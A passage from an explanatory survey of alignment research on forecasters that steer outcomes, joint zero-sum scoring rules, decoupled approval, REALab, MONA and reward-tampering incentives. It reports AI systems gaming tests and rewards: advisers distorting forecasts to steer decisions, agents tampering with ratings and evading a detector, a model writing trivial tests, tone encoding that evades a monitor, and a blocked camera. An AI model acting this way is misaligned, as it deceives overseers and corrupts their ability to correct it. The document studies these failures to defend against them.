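*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* allows records of what a Predictor's answers caused to enter its successor's dataset, as long as the successor has its own training run and treats the records as ordinary observations. This does not reward the first Predictor, because its training has ended, but two problems could arise.

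If the records leave out the published forecasts, the successors' forecasts may drift. Each successor would forecast the profit that its predecessor's forecast had produced, so for the baseline-6 company the forecasts would climb from 6 towards 10.5. They would end up where an oracle that benefited from influence would have put them, even though no training run rewarded influence. Developers can prevent this by recording each forecast next to its outcome. A successor could then learn that each extra unit of forecast adds 0.6 to the profit, and records from before the first forecast would show what the company earns without one.

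The other problem arises if developers save money by continuing to train the old model. Training changes a model less when its forecasts came true, because it has less error on the new records. Over many rounds, habits that make forecasts come true would tend to survive. Starting each run from random parameters prevents this, and Fornasiere and colleagues plan to do so. However, this requires a full training run each time the developers want to include new events.

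### Models that sell

The introduction to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* rules out letting deployment outcomes shape the selection of future Predictors, but Requirement 3.36 covers only the rules inside a training process. A company could comply with the requirement and still release several finished models and keep the one that sells best.

Suppose a company sells founders two forecasting products that differ only in how they break ties. When 0.9 and 0.1 are both self-consistent answers, the first product tends to answer 0.9 and the second tends to answer 0.1. Most of the first product's customers succeed and renew their subscriptions, while most of the second's go out of business. The company keeps the first product because of what its answers brought about, even if nobody there has thought about influence.

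Selection through sales carries much less information than training does. Choosing one model out of ten supplies at most 3.3 bits, so ten such choices supply at most 33. That is far too little to specify an elaborate plan, but a habit of optimism needs only about one bit. The market could therefore easily select for cheerful or alarming forecasts, but it would be much less likely to produce the coordinated deception that most worries LawZero.

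LawZero's philanthropic funding reduces this pressure on its models, but a company that adopted the design would face it. The company could compare models only on a fixed set of past questions and keep sales figures from the people who choose among the models. It would still have to resist dropping an accurate product that customers disliked.

### Criticism and evidence

A model trained without a reward for steering may still have goals. One participant in *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, an online forum discussion, points out that developers normally make a predictor by fitting a model to past observations, which gives it no incentive to influence the future. The discussion also includes the opposing argument that planning towards goals is more general than a collection of rules of thumb, so the model that best fits the past may be a planner.

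LawZero's researchers reply that a hidden planner would be detectable in one of two ways. Its plan might appear in the intermediate claims that the Predictor has to state to support its more careful answers, or its answers would depart from the posterior and increase the training error. They concede that a model could hold beliefs it never expresses in language. Their reply is also weaker for a planner that answers accurately throughout training and inaccurately only later.

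A Predictor with a fixed dataset also can't run experiments. If two theories fit all the records equally well, it averages their predictions and does nothing to determine which is right. People or the scaffold can gather new evidence and include it with a question, but the Predictor will not learn by trial and error as many current agents do.

That limitation has commercial consequences. In April 2026 Rob Wiblin interviewed Bengio for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. According to Wiblin's notes, the biggest practical objection until recently was the demand for agents. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the same kind of mathematics can produce an agent with similar guarantees. Critics also doubt that the approach would be so technically solid in practice, according to the notes, and fear that it will arrive too late because leading models advance so quickly and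 cost so much to match.

The July paper does not cover such agents, and it warns that training the Predictor on feedback from its actions would bring back the pressure to steer outcomes. Even without that feedback, the Predictor's outputs would have more effect inside an agent, because the agent would act on them. A program that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player once someone plays its top-rated moves, and its mistakes then lose games.

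The paper reports no experiments. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says the team has proposed tests of those assumptions. In one test, researchers would train many Predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but finding none would not establish it.

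The random walk would make a much easier first experiment. Researchers could train one small model on recordings of old walks and reward another for the Brier scores of its own published forecasts. If the theory is right, only the second should learn to publish 1/4 and 3/4.

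## Joint scoring rules: rival predictors instead of exclusion

People often ask for forecasts because they have to choose between actions. The adviser that supplies the forecasts then influences the outcome through that choice, even if it has no other power and nobody else hears its forecasts. The person choosing could exclude the adviser from scoring, but would then have no way to train it or check its accuracy. Hudson developed joint scoring rules, which instead score the adviser against a rival so that it gains nothing by steering the choice.

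### An adviser that picks its own test

Suppose a factory has time to try only one of two repairs on a broken machine. Repair A works with probability 0.6 and repair B with probability 0.05. An AI adviser knows both probabilities and forecasts the chance of success for each repair. It receives a Brier score only for the repair the factory tries, because nobody finds out whether the other would have worked.

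If the adviser is honest, the factory tries A and the adviser expects a score of −(0.6 × 0.4), or −0.24. If it reports 0.04 for A and 0.05 for B, the factory tries B and the adviser expects −(0.05 × 0.95), or −0.0475. The adviser gains 0.1925, and the chance of a working machine falls from 60% to 5%. The false forecast for A does not lower its score because the factory never tries A. The adviser would look excellent in the factory's records, since it predicted that B would probably fail and B usually did.

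Exaggerating B's chances would also lead the factory to choose B, but the forecast would then be scored against B's actual result. A forecast of 0.61 for B has an expected score of −0.3611. The adviser therefore gains by understating the chances of actions whose results are uncertain, not by exaggerating the chances of bad ones.

### The impossibility result

In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring formula can solve this problem in every case. A symmetric formula treats all outcomes alike, as the Brier score does when it gives a correct forecast of failure as much credit as a correct forecast of success. Their proof covers a single forecaster and a decision maker who always takes the action with the most attractive forecast. To solve the problem, a formula must ensure that the forecaster always does best by being honest about the best action, so that the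 decision maker takes it, and loses nothing by being honest about the others.

An asymmetric formula can, for example by adding one point to the Brier score whenever the repair works. An honest adviser then expects 0.36 from A and 0.0025 from B, so it wants the factory to choose A. Setting the bonus is easy when the only outcomes are success and failure and everyone prefers success. With many possible outcomes, the decision maker must value each one in advance, which Hudson considers one of the hardest parts of making AI systems do what people want. The bonus also gives the adviser a stake in the result, so an adviser that could alter the repair log would have a new reason to do so.

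The factory could instead choose partly at random. Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that a single adviser has an incentive to be honest about every action if the decision maker gives each action some chance of being chosen and divides the adviser's score by the chance of the action taken. Suppose the factory takes the better-looking action 99% of the time and the other 1%. The adviser's expected score is −0.24 − 0.0475 whichever action looks better, so it can't gain by steering. But the factory must sometimes try a repair it expects to fail, and a hospital could hardly do the same with treatments. The scores also become very noisy. If the factory tried B on the 1% draw and B worked, an honest adviser would receive −90.25.

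### Asking for a single forecast

A decision maker might try to avoid the problem by asking for one forecast that already takes the decision into account. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast is self-consistent, because patients forecast at 90% get the extra care, which lowers their risk to 20%, while patients forecast at 20% don't get it, so their risk is 90%. The forecast with the best score is exactly 70%, at which the patients get no extra care and 90% of them die.

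In gentler cases, a self-consistent forecast exists but the best-scoring one lies some distance away. Oesterheld and colleagues worked out how far. Let *R*(*q*) again be the probability of the event after people read the forecast *q*, and suppose that each extra point of forecast adds *α* points to that probability. With the Brier score, their analysis implies that the best-scoring forecast, if it is neither 0 nor 1, satisfies

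*q* − *R*(*q*) = *α*(*q* − ½)

The left side is the forecast's error. It grows with the forecaster's influence and with the forecast's distance from one half. If *α* is 0.3 and the self-consistent forecast is 0.7, the best-scoring forecast is 0.85, which makes the event's probability 0.745. The forecaster exaggerates by more than ten percentage points and gains only 0.009 in expected score. At an *α* of 0.5, the error can reach 25 points.

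Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated ways the world could respond to a forecast. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.100 from the true probabilities and 0.152 from the self-consistent forecast, measured as the straight-line distance between two lists of probabilities.

A different proper scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes, but only for questions with two outcomes. Even then, the penalty for an error of a given size has to vary enormously with the probability. A small error might carry a large penalty near 2/3 and almost none near 1/2, so a model trained this way could be inaccurate about events with even odds. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that some error must remain when there are three or more outcomes, and that for small amounts of influence it grows at least in proportion to the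 influence.

They found that changing the training procedure works better than changing the formula. The procedure treats the latest outcomes as given, fits the forecast to them, publishes it, and repeats. Because it never searches for forecasts that would produce easier outcomes, it can settle only on a self-consistent one. A prediction market in which every trader is small also ends up close to a self-consistent forecast. The intensive care unit example has no self-consistent forecast, so the forecasts would jump between 90% and 20% forever.

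If a question has several self-consistent forecasts, the one the procedure reaches depends on where it starts. In the earlier bank example, forecasts that start at 0.3 fall to 0.1, while forecasts that start at 0.7 rise to 0.9 and probably ruin the bank. The forecaster has no incentive to prefer either result, but the difference matters to the bank's customers.

### Scoring the difference

Hudson goes back to asking for a separate forecast for each action, and adds a second predictor. Each predictor receives its own score for the chosen action minus its rival's score for the same action. (With more than two, it is the predictor's own score minus the average of the others'.) If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the two forecasts for the chosen action and *p* is its true chance of success, the first predictor's expected score under the Brier rule is

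(*q*₂ − *p*)² − (*q*₁ − *p*)²

The ordinary Brier score also contains the uncertainty term −*p*(1 − *p*), which gives the adviser a reason to prefer B. Both predictors face the same uncertainty, so subtracting one score from the other removes that term. The two resulting scores always add up to zero, and two honest predictors each expect a score of zero whichever action the factory tries.

The factory also needs a rule for when the predictors disagree. In Hudson's main theorem, the decision maker believes the more favourable forecast for each action and then takes the action that looks best. The table shows the expected scores in the repair example.

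| Adviser's forecasts (A, B) | Rival's forecasts (A, B) | Factory tries | Adviser's score | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.05 | 0.6, 0.05 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 0.04, 0.05 | 0.6, 0.05 | A | −0.3136 | 0.3136 |
| 0.6, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.05 | B | −0.4225 | 0.4225 |
| 0.04, 0.05 | 0.04, 0.05 | B | 0 | 0 |

Understating A's prospects no longer works if the rival is honest, because the factory believes the rival, tries A and exposes the error. If both predictors understate A's prospects, the factory chooses B, but either predictor could gain 0.3136 by switching to the truth. The last row is therefore not an equilibrium, which would require that neither predictor could do better by changing only its own forecasts.

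The theorem generalises this. When there are at least two predictors and they all know the true probabilities, the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, and every predictor is honest about that action. Hudson also proved that, among symmetric formulas, only this kind of zero-sum score can achieve this result whatever the decision maker's preferences. A developer is therefore unlikely to create these incentives by accident.

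Forecasts for the untried actions may still be wrong, but not by much if those actions are nearly as good as the best one. Suppose the factory has a third option, C, which works with probability 0.55, and the adviser forecasts 0.3. The rival can get the factory to try C by reporting just over 0.6 for it. The rival's penalty is then 0.0025 and the adviser's is 0.0625, so the rival comes out 0.06 ahead. The adviser avoids this loss only if its forecast for C is within five percentage points of the truth.

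A decision maker who dislikes ignoring half the forecasts can average them instead. With two predictors, this works for anyone who ranks actions by expected value. With three or more, all of them may understate the value of the best action, and if only one switches to an honest forecast, the average may not rise enough to change the decision. Hudson proved that averaging works again if predictors can form groups, because several of them can then correct the forecast together and gain from doing so.

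The listed actions also need to be specific. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, a predictor can still influence what they order. The diner can list every dish without needing a forecast for each one by splitting the list in half, using forecasts to choose the better half, and repeating. A list of 1,000 dishes takes about ten rounds.

### The experiments

Hudson tested the idea in an artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random parameters set the true probabilities. A simulated user chose actions based on the forecasts, favoring those with better predicted outcomes but giving every action some chance. The training algorithm could account for how changing the forecasts would change the user's choice, so a model trained alone had a direct incentive to steer that choice.

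The model trained alone learned to steer the user. By the end, it had the most accurate forecasts for the actions the user took, but its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The user's results stopped improving earlier and at a lower level than with zero-sum training, which improved both kinds of accuracy. As the model's forecast for an action got worse, it gained more by discouraging the user from taking that action, so the steering and the inaccuracy reinforced each other.

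In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer the user's choice. One group then trained without any reward for influencing that choice, much as if it were learning from historical data. A second group trained with the zero-sum score, using two slightly different versions of the same model as rivals, and it stopped steering faster and more completely. Hudson suggests that the more accurate version had an incentive to get the neglected actions chosen, which gave training a chance to correct the forecasts for them.

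These results show that the mechanism can work in a small world designed to provoke steering. They don't establish how often ordinary training produces steering, or whether zero-sum scores would stop it in a large language model. Hudson has since founded a nonprofit, Principled Agents, with a grant of £132,000 from the UK's AI Security Institute. Johannes Treutlein, a former coauthor of Hudson's, recommends on the nonprofit's funding page early tests of such ideas on leading models and realistic tasks.

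### A rival that knows less

The theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Suppose the adviser's rival knows nothing about machines and always answers 0.5, and the factory averages the forecasts. An honest adviser expects to beat this rival by 0.01 on A, where 0.5 is nearly right, but by 0.2025 on B. If the adviser reports 0.04 for A and 0.05 for B, the averages are 0.27 and 0.275, so the factory tries B. The adviser gains 0.1925, the same as it did with no rival.

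A better-informed rival would reduce the incentive to influence outcomes, but some incentive remains wherever one predictor knows more than the other. Hudson tried and failed to extend the theorem to predictors with private information, and concluded in a report on the project that such an extension probably doesn't exist without unrealistic assumptions. The report recommended using two versions of one model, which have the same information. In the experiments, the two versions differed only in which random parts of the network the program switched off.

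### Copies and collusion

Two copies of a model give the same forecasts, so the difference between their scores is always zero, whether or not they are honest. Training can still improve them, because the algorithm holds one copy's forecast fixed and calculates how a small change in the other's would affect that difference. But a developer could not use it to tell which saved versions of a model are honest, because every version would score zero against its own copy.

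A model that can reason about its situation poses a harder problem. It may realise that its copy will give the same answer, so nothing it reports can change its score. If it also prefers action B for some reason of its own, both copies can report 0.04 for A without lowering their scores, as in the last row of the table. Separate rivals would each have an incentive of 0.3136 to break such an arrangement, but copies that expect to act alike would have none.

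Two rivals can't collude to raise their combined score, because it is always zero. They would need some other reason to cooperate, such as a shared goal or a payment outside the scoring system. A group of three is more vulnerable to collusion, since two members could steer the decision towards a subject the third predicts poorly, raising their own combined score and lowering the third's.

Developers also have to reward predictors for how much their scores differ, not just for winning. If an event has a probability of 0.6 and the rival reports 0.6, a predictor that reports 0.61 wins whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do et al., 2026) cites research showing that winner-take-all forecasting contests push forecasts to extremes in this way. A company runs such a contest when it tests two models and releases only the winner.

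### Influence and stakes outside the score

Zero-sum scoring cancels only the influence that works through the decision. If a predictor can also change the event directly, competition increases the reward for doing so. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.05 and the rival reports 0.05. A predictor that reports 1 and then causes the event beats its rival by 0.9025. With an ordinary Brier score, causing the event would have improved on an honest forecast by only 0.0475. The predictor gains most by causing events that its rival considers unlikely.

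Other readers may also act on a forecast. The intensive care unit can ask for the risk with and without extra care because it decides which patients get that care. A newspaper can't list everything its readers might do after seeing a forecast of a bank run, so the listed actions wouldn't cover all of the forecast's influence.

An adviser may also have a stake in the decision. Suppose a coding agent may change a program without asking only if it reports at least 80% confidence that the change will work, and the true chance is 60%. Reporting 80% worsens its expected Brier score by 0.04, so it will exaggerate if acting alone is worth more to it than that. Lovén and colleagues proved that when some tasks are too hard for an agent to do reliably, it cannot always choose the most useful action while also reporting its confidence accurately and acting without permission. All five of their hypotheses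 held up in an experiment with 540 configurations, in which a program picked the highest-scoring of several model answers.

An honest rival doesn't remove this stake, and a supervisor who believes the more favourable forecast would still approve the change. Averaging the two forecasts would help, because the agent would have to report 1 to raise the average to 0.8, which would lower its expected score by 0.16. Lovén and colleagues propose, among other remedies, separating the roles, which amounts to excluding the agent from judging its own work.

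In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) consider agents whose preferences and abilities the designer does not know. In one example, each agent earns a reward for how well its report predicts the other agents' reports, which gives it a reason to reveal its preferences. The designer then sets a further reward that cancels the agent's private interest in the decision. They prove that this can produce any outcome the designer wants if agents of different types have different beliefs about one another and rewards are free and unlimited. They treat the result as a theoretical benchmark because it depends on fine details of what the agents believe.

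### When a rival is better than exclusion

Excluding an interested adviser does little harm if an outsider knows enough to rank the options. In the repair example, anyone who understands that A is much more likely to work than B will make the right choice, even if their forecasts are ten points off. The factory can ask an engineer or a model that it doesn't score on this repair. If the choice is between A at 0.6 and C at 0.55, the same ten-point error could lead to the wrong repair, so the interested adviser's knowledge becomes worth keeping.

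A ban often loses that knowledge, as when a market bars ministers from betting on cabinet decisions. Courts face a similar problem when every available judge has a conflict, and the rule of necessity lets one of them hear the case anyway. Unlike markets and courts, a developer can copy a model along with everything it knows. If only one model has read a hospital's records, a copy of it can serve as an equally informed rival.

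Unlike erasure, a joint score also produces a forecast for each treatment the hospital might choose, and every patient's result can count towards training.

The method would suit a hospital choosing between a few well-defined treatments if it used two versions of a model that could only answer questions and its doctors kept the forecasts to themselves. If either version also controlled the drug pumps on the ward, the hospital should stop scoring the forecasts, because that version could beat its rival by changing what happened to the patient.

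## Decoupled approval: scoring a different action from the one taken

An agent that controls software or equipment can sometimes change the rating it receives, for example by editing the file that stores it. A rival predictor doesn't remove that power, and a developer can't always block access to the file when the agent needs broad access to do its job. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) leaves the agent that power and proposes a form of recusal in which the agent takes one action and learns only from the rating of another, which it picks independently.

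### When the agent can corrupt every rating

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the training algorithm receives exactly the reward the supervisor gave. Uesato and colleagues drop this assumption. Their example is a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. The assistant could earn high ratings by being useful, or by gradually making the user easier to please.

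They describe such cases as corrupt-feedback decision problems. At each step, the agent takes an action that moves the world from state *s* to a new state *s*′, and asks the supervisor about an action *k*. The supervisor's true answer is *δ*(*s*, *k*), but the training algorithm receives a version that the new state may have corrupted.

No algorithm can learn if corruption can take any form, because the agent might replace every rating with the same number. Uesato and colleagues therefore analyse a simpler kind, in which tampering adds a fixed amount to whatever rating arrives:

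received rating = *δ*(*s*, *k*) + *c*(*s*′)

The bonus *c* depends on what the agent did, but it is the same whichever action the question was about.

The ratings express approval, so the supervisor considers long-term effects when rating an action. The agent can then learn whether to take that action from its rating alone, without adding up rewards from later steps.

One defence is to have the agent wait for a rating of each action before taking it. Even tampering would then get an honest rating. But the supervisor would have to answer before every step, and the agents in the main experiments took roughly 100 million steps. Decoupling gives similar protection and lets the supervisor answer later.

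### The algorithm

The simplest version adapts policy gradients, a method that makes highly rated actions more likely. The policy, *π*, is the agent's set of probabilities for its possible actions in each state. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Observe the current state *s*.
2. Draw an action *a* to take from *π*. Separately draw an action *k* to ask about, also from *π*.
3. Take action *a*, which leads to state *s*′.
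4. Receive the supervisor's rating of *k*, including any corruption that *a* caused. Call this number *d*.
5. Change the policy's parameters by *α* × *d* × ∇log *π*(*k* | *s*).

In the last step, *α* sets the size of the change, and ∇log *π*(*k* | *s*) is the direction that most increases the log-probability of *k*. Action *a* gets neither credit nor blame. If *k* always equaled *a*, this would be the ordinary policy-gradient algorithm.

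Like erasure, decoupled approval uses a random draw to separate what the agent affects from what the developer scores. But it produces a rating at every step, whereas erasure leaves most answers unscored.

### One against ten

Uesato and colleagues give an example with two actions. The supervisor rates the honest action 1 and the tampering action 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the supervisor gives. The table shows the rating the algorithm receives in each case.

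| Action taken | Question about the honest action | Question about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 11 | 10 |

Ordinary training uses ratings only for the action the agent took, so it includes only the 1 and the 10, and the agent learns to tamper. Decoupled training uses all four ratings. If the agent tampers half the time, this raises the average rating for each action by 5, to 6 for honesty and 5 for tampering. If it tampers 90% of the time, the averages are 10 and 9. The average for honesty is 1 higher however often the agent tampers.

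The proof that this works for any number of actions is short. Write *g* for ∇log *π*(*k* | *s*). Leaving out *α*, the average update is

E[(*δ* + *c*) × *g*] = E[*δ* × *g*] + E[*c*] × E[*g*]

The first term on the right is the update that uncorrupted ratings would give. The second can be written as a product because *c* depends only on the action taken, *g* depends only on the action asked about, and the agent draws the two independently. It is zero because E[*g*] is zero:

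E[*g*] = Σ *π*(*k*) ∇log *π*(*k*) = Σ ∇*π*(*k*) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of the actions always add up to 1, so training can't make every action more likely at once. A bonus that is the same for every question therefore has no effect on average.

In the example, suppose a single parameter controls the choice and the agent currently tampers half the time. Then *g* is 0.5 for a question about honesty and −0.5 for one about tampering. The average decoupled update is 0.25 towards honesty, the same as with no corruption, while the ordinary update averages 2.25 towards tampering. But individual decoupled updates range from −5 to 5.5, compared with 0 to 0.5 when ratings are uncorrupted. By this arithmetic, the algorithm in its plain form would need about 220 times as many samples as it would with uncorrupted ratings to estimate the average update equally well, though the noise shrinks as the agent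 tampers less.

### A hidden link between the two draws

Independent draws at each step were not enough for Q-learning, another common algorithm. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of each action's rating and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. When Uesato and colleagues added only decoupling, Q-learning often still learned to tamper in the two-action example.

This happened because the policy changes during training. While the agent's estimate for tampering is higher than its estimates for other actions, it both tampers more and asks about tampering more. Questions about tampering therefore tend to come when ratings are inflated, even though the agent draws the action it takes and the action it asks about independently at any given moment. Giving more weight to answers about actions the agent rarely asks about corrects for this.

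Uesato and colleagues ran each version 100 times from random starting estimates. With the correction, 98% of runs favoured the honest action more than 80% of the time. That share was 15% without the correction and zero without decoupling.

### Ratings made of blocks

To test the method with neural networks, the same group built a simulated 3D world in which ratings are physical objects. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a register made of two blocks whose positions encode a number. An agent can corrupt the next reading by moving one block, or every later reading by moving the other.

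In the main task, the agent walks around a room collecting small apples worth 1 point each. It can also stand on a sensor to unlock a door to a large apple worth 10 points. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

A neural network trained on the task with rewards that no agent could corrupt served as the supervisor. It rated actions by the score they were expected to lead to, with no penalty for tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the blocks' reading ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

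| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards the agent can't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |
| Rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |

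The agent in the first row had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is a reasonable estimate of how often agents disturb them by accident. Decoupled policy gradients matched that rate and scored slightly higher than ordinary approval, but the gap of 0.3 is within the variation between training runs.

The ordinary approval agents collected apples until their route happened to take them near a register block, and then picked it up or threw it. They learned each action from its immediate rating, so they had no reason to walk across the room to tamper later. Decoupling also removed the incentive to tamper when a block was within reach.

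The detector was a separate network, trained to recognise tampering, that ended the episode when it detected any. It worked well on an agent it had not encountered before, stopping 98% of that agent's episodes. But an agent that trained against the detector learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

In a second task, the stand-in supervisor had learned to avoid tampering. Agents that learned from rewards in the blocks still tampered in 68% of episodes, but every approval agent tampered in 3% or fewer, with or without decoupling. So decoupling may add little when the supervisor already gives tampering low scores.

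Decoupled approval is more useful when the supervisor can't recognise tampering. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, notes in the Alignment Newsletter that the supervisor only has to avoid rewarding tampering. If an assistant proposes rewriting the file of satisfaction ratings, the supervisor needs to see that this wouldn't help the user, but doesn't need to realise that it would corrupt the training.

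### When tampering raises only its own rating

The proof fails if tampering raises the ratings of some actions more than others. Suppose tampering adds 10 only to ratings of tampering. If the agent tampers with probability *p*, the average ratings are 1 for honesty and 10*p* for tampering. When *p* is below 10%, honesty has the higher average, so training makes tampering rarer. Above 10%, tampering has the higher average, and training makes it more common until the agent is again choosing between a rating of 1 for honesty and 10 for tampering.

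Persuading a user to enjoy flattery would have this effect, because it would raise the ratings of flattering answers only. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and think their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect the method could still work if the agent rarely takes such actions at first, which is consistent with the 10% threshold, but they have not proved it. Their experiments barely test this, because moving a block can't permanently raise the ratings of particular actions.

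*Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a related problem in language models that learn from human ratings. It argues that such training can reinforce a bias, such as promoting a brand, when the bias tends to appear in better answers. If a model's best answers also tend to mention a certain product, people who choose the best answers will reward the mentions too. This can happen without poisoned data, and the model doesn't need to know it is in training. Decoupling wouldn't help, because the answers the model asks about would carry the same bias as the answers it gives.

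Decoupling also can't undo an act of tampering. Shah points out that REALab puts the blocks back after each episode, whereas a real agent might corrupt its ratings permanently. Training that doesn't reinforce tampering is enough when each act does little damage, but not when a single act can rewrite the program that computes the reward, because the first attempt does the harm. Shah adds that a future system that reasons about its incentives before acting might never try it, because it would have nothing to gain.

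### Rating actions that never happen

The supervisor has to judge actions that the agent usually hasn't taken. Suppose a coding agent asks about deleting an old folder to free up space. If the agent had deleted it, the supervisor might have noticed that the nightly backup stopped working. Under decoupling, the agent may not delete the folder, so a supervisor who doesn't know that the backup depends on it could rate the idea highly. Decoupling would not correct that mistaken rating, and the agent would learn to delete folders.

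REALab avoided this problem by using a supervisor that had already mastered the task. People seldom have that much foresight. Having them rate forecasts this way would be of little use, because the agent would learn to agree with them whether or not they were right.

The size of an action also matters. Few people could rate a single command to a robot's motor, while "go to the kitchen" is easy to judge. But larger actions leave more room for tampering along the way, so the developer has to choose actions large enough for the supervisor to understand but too small to hide much tampering.

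### MONA

In January 2025 a group at Google DeepMind, including Shah, published Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a related method for agents that work in several steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) is concerned with plans in which an early step sets up later cheating.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each step credit for the rewards that come after it, so an agent can learn to prepare a cheat. In its basic form, MONA trains each step only on

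immediate reward + approval

The supervisor gives approval by predicting how useful the step will be. If the agent cheats later, the step that made the cheating possible earns no reward from it.

The approval agents in REALab were trained in much the same way, and they still tampered when a block was within reach. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the rating of its current step, for instance by misleading the person who gives it. A developer can combine the two methods, as in REALab's decoupled agents.

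### Easy tests, loaded words and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods received the same rewards in the two settings that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash.

In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem, and the program's reward depended on how many of the tests it passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that almost any program could pass. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model earned less reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer,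 to leave room for improvement during training.

Decoupling alone wouldn't have fixed this. The easy tests already exist by the time the model writes its program, so a bad program passes them whether the model submits it or only asks for it to be scored. MONA intervenes earlier, by not rewarding the model for making the tests easy.

In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the invented data, the correct decision was to accept every Welsh applicant and reject every English one, while income and expenses predicted the correct decision only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4.

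The ordinary model scored well above that. It had learned to describe English applicants in a more negative tone and to use that tone when deciding. Its score fell sharply when the researchers swapped only the nationalities. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality almost never caught this use of tone. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions, and the model still encoded nationality in the tone, probably because its earlier training had made it less likely to mention nationality. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and swapping nationalities made little difference.

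In the third setting, an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the project's published data, the cheating rate was 91.5% at the end of ordinary training and 0% at the end of MONA training. The MONA agent did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

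### What MONA gives up

The loan model gave up reward that its designers never wanted it to earn. In other tasks, an agent trained with MONA would also give up good strategies that the supervisor can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a mistake and only later recognised that it was brilliant. A supervisor would probably have rated the move poorly, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it.

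For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, when developers could still detect and correct cheating by those systems. They intended it for more capable systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

A developer might try to recover the lost performance by letting the supervisor see how things turn out. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this in the loan setting, where a fixed copy of the model made the decision and the result served as approval for the summary. The cheating came back because the model learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the fixed copy. The researchers warn that using a prediction market for approval would be risky for a similar reason. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and drive up the approval, without anyone telling the supervisor why.

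Approval therefore has to come from someone's judgment of the plan, which takes a lot of effort. Heath tested an easier substitute in the box-pushing world, using small statistical models trained to predict whether an action belonged to honest or cheating behaviour. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, and an agent that fails this often has few chances to cheat. The longest runs also had only 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it is unclear whether more training would have taught the agent to do the task or to block the camera.

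## Reward tampering: removing the incentive to change the reward function

Decoupled approval and MONA help once a developer knows that an agent could gain by tampering. The developer can use a causal influence diagram to find such incentives before training starts.

### Finding an incentive on paper

The diagram shows a decision, the things it affects and the reward, with arrows from causes to effects. Suppose a courier company rewards a routing program for fast deliveries. The diagram has arrows from the route to the delivery time and to the noise on residential streets, from the weather to the delivery time, and from the delivery time to the reward.

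Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that an agent making a single decision can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to the reward. The delivery time is on such a chain. The weather isn't, because the program can't change it, and neither is the noise, because it doesn't affect the reward. The program may still send vans down quiet streets at night, but only as a side effect of choosing fast routes.

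They define the incentive precisely. Let *U* be the reward when the agent decides as well as it can. Now suppose that one variable *X* behaves as if the agent had decided *d*, while everything else follows from the actual decision, and call the resulting reward *U*(*X*_*d*). The agent has an incentive to control *X* if, for some *d*,

E[*U*(*X*_*d*)] ≠ E[*U*]

The incentive can exist only if the diagram has a chain through *X*, but a chain doesn't guarantee the incentive, because the effects along it might be zero or cancel out.

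Their main example is a recommender that chooses posts and earns a reward for each click. The posts affect clicks both directly and indirectly, by changing users' opinions, so the recommender may gain by changing those opinions. For instance, it could show posts that stir strong emotions if emotional users' clicks are easier to predict.

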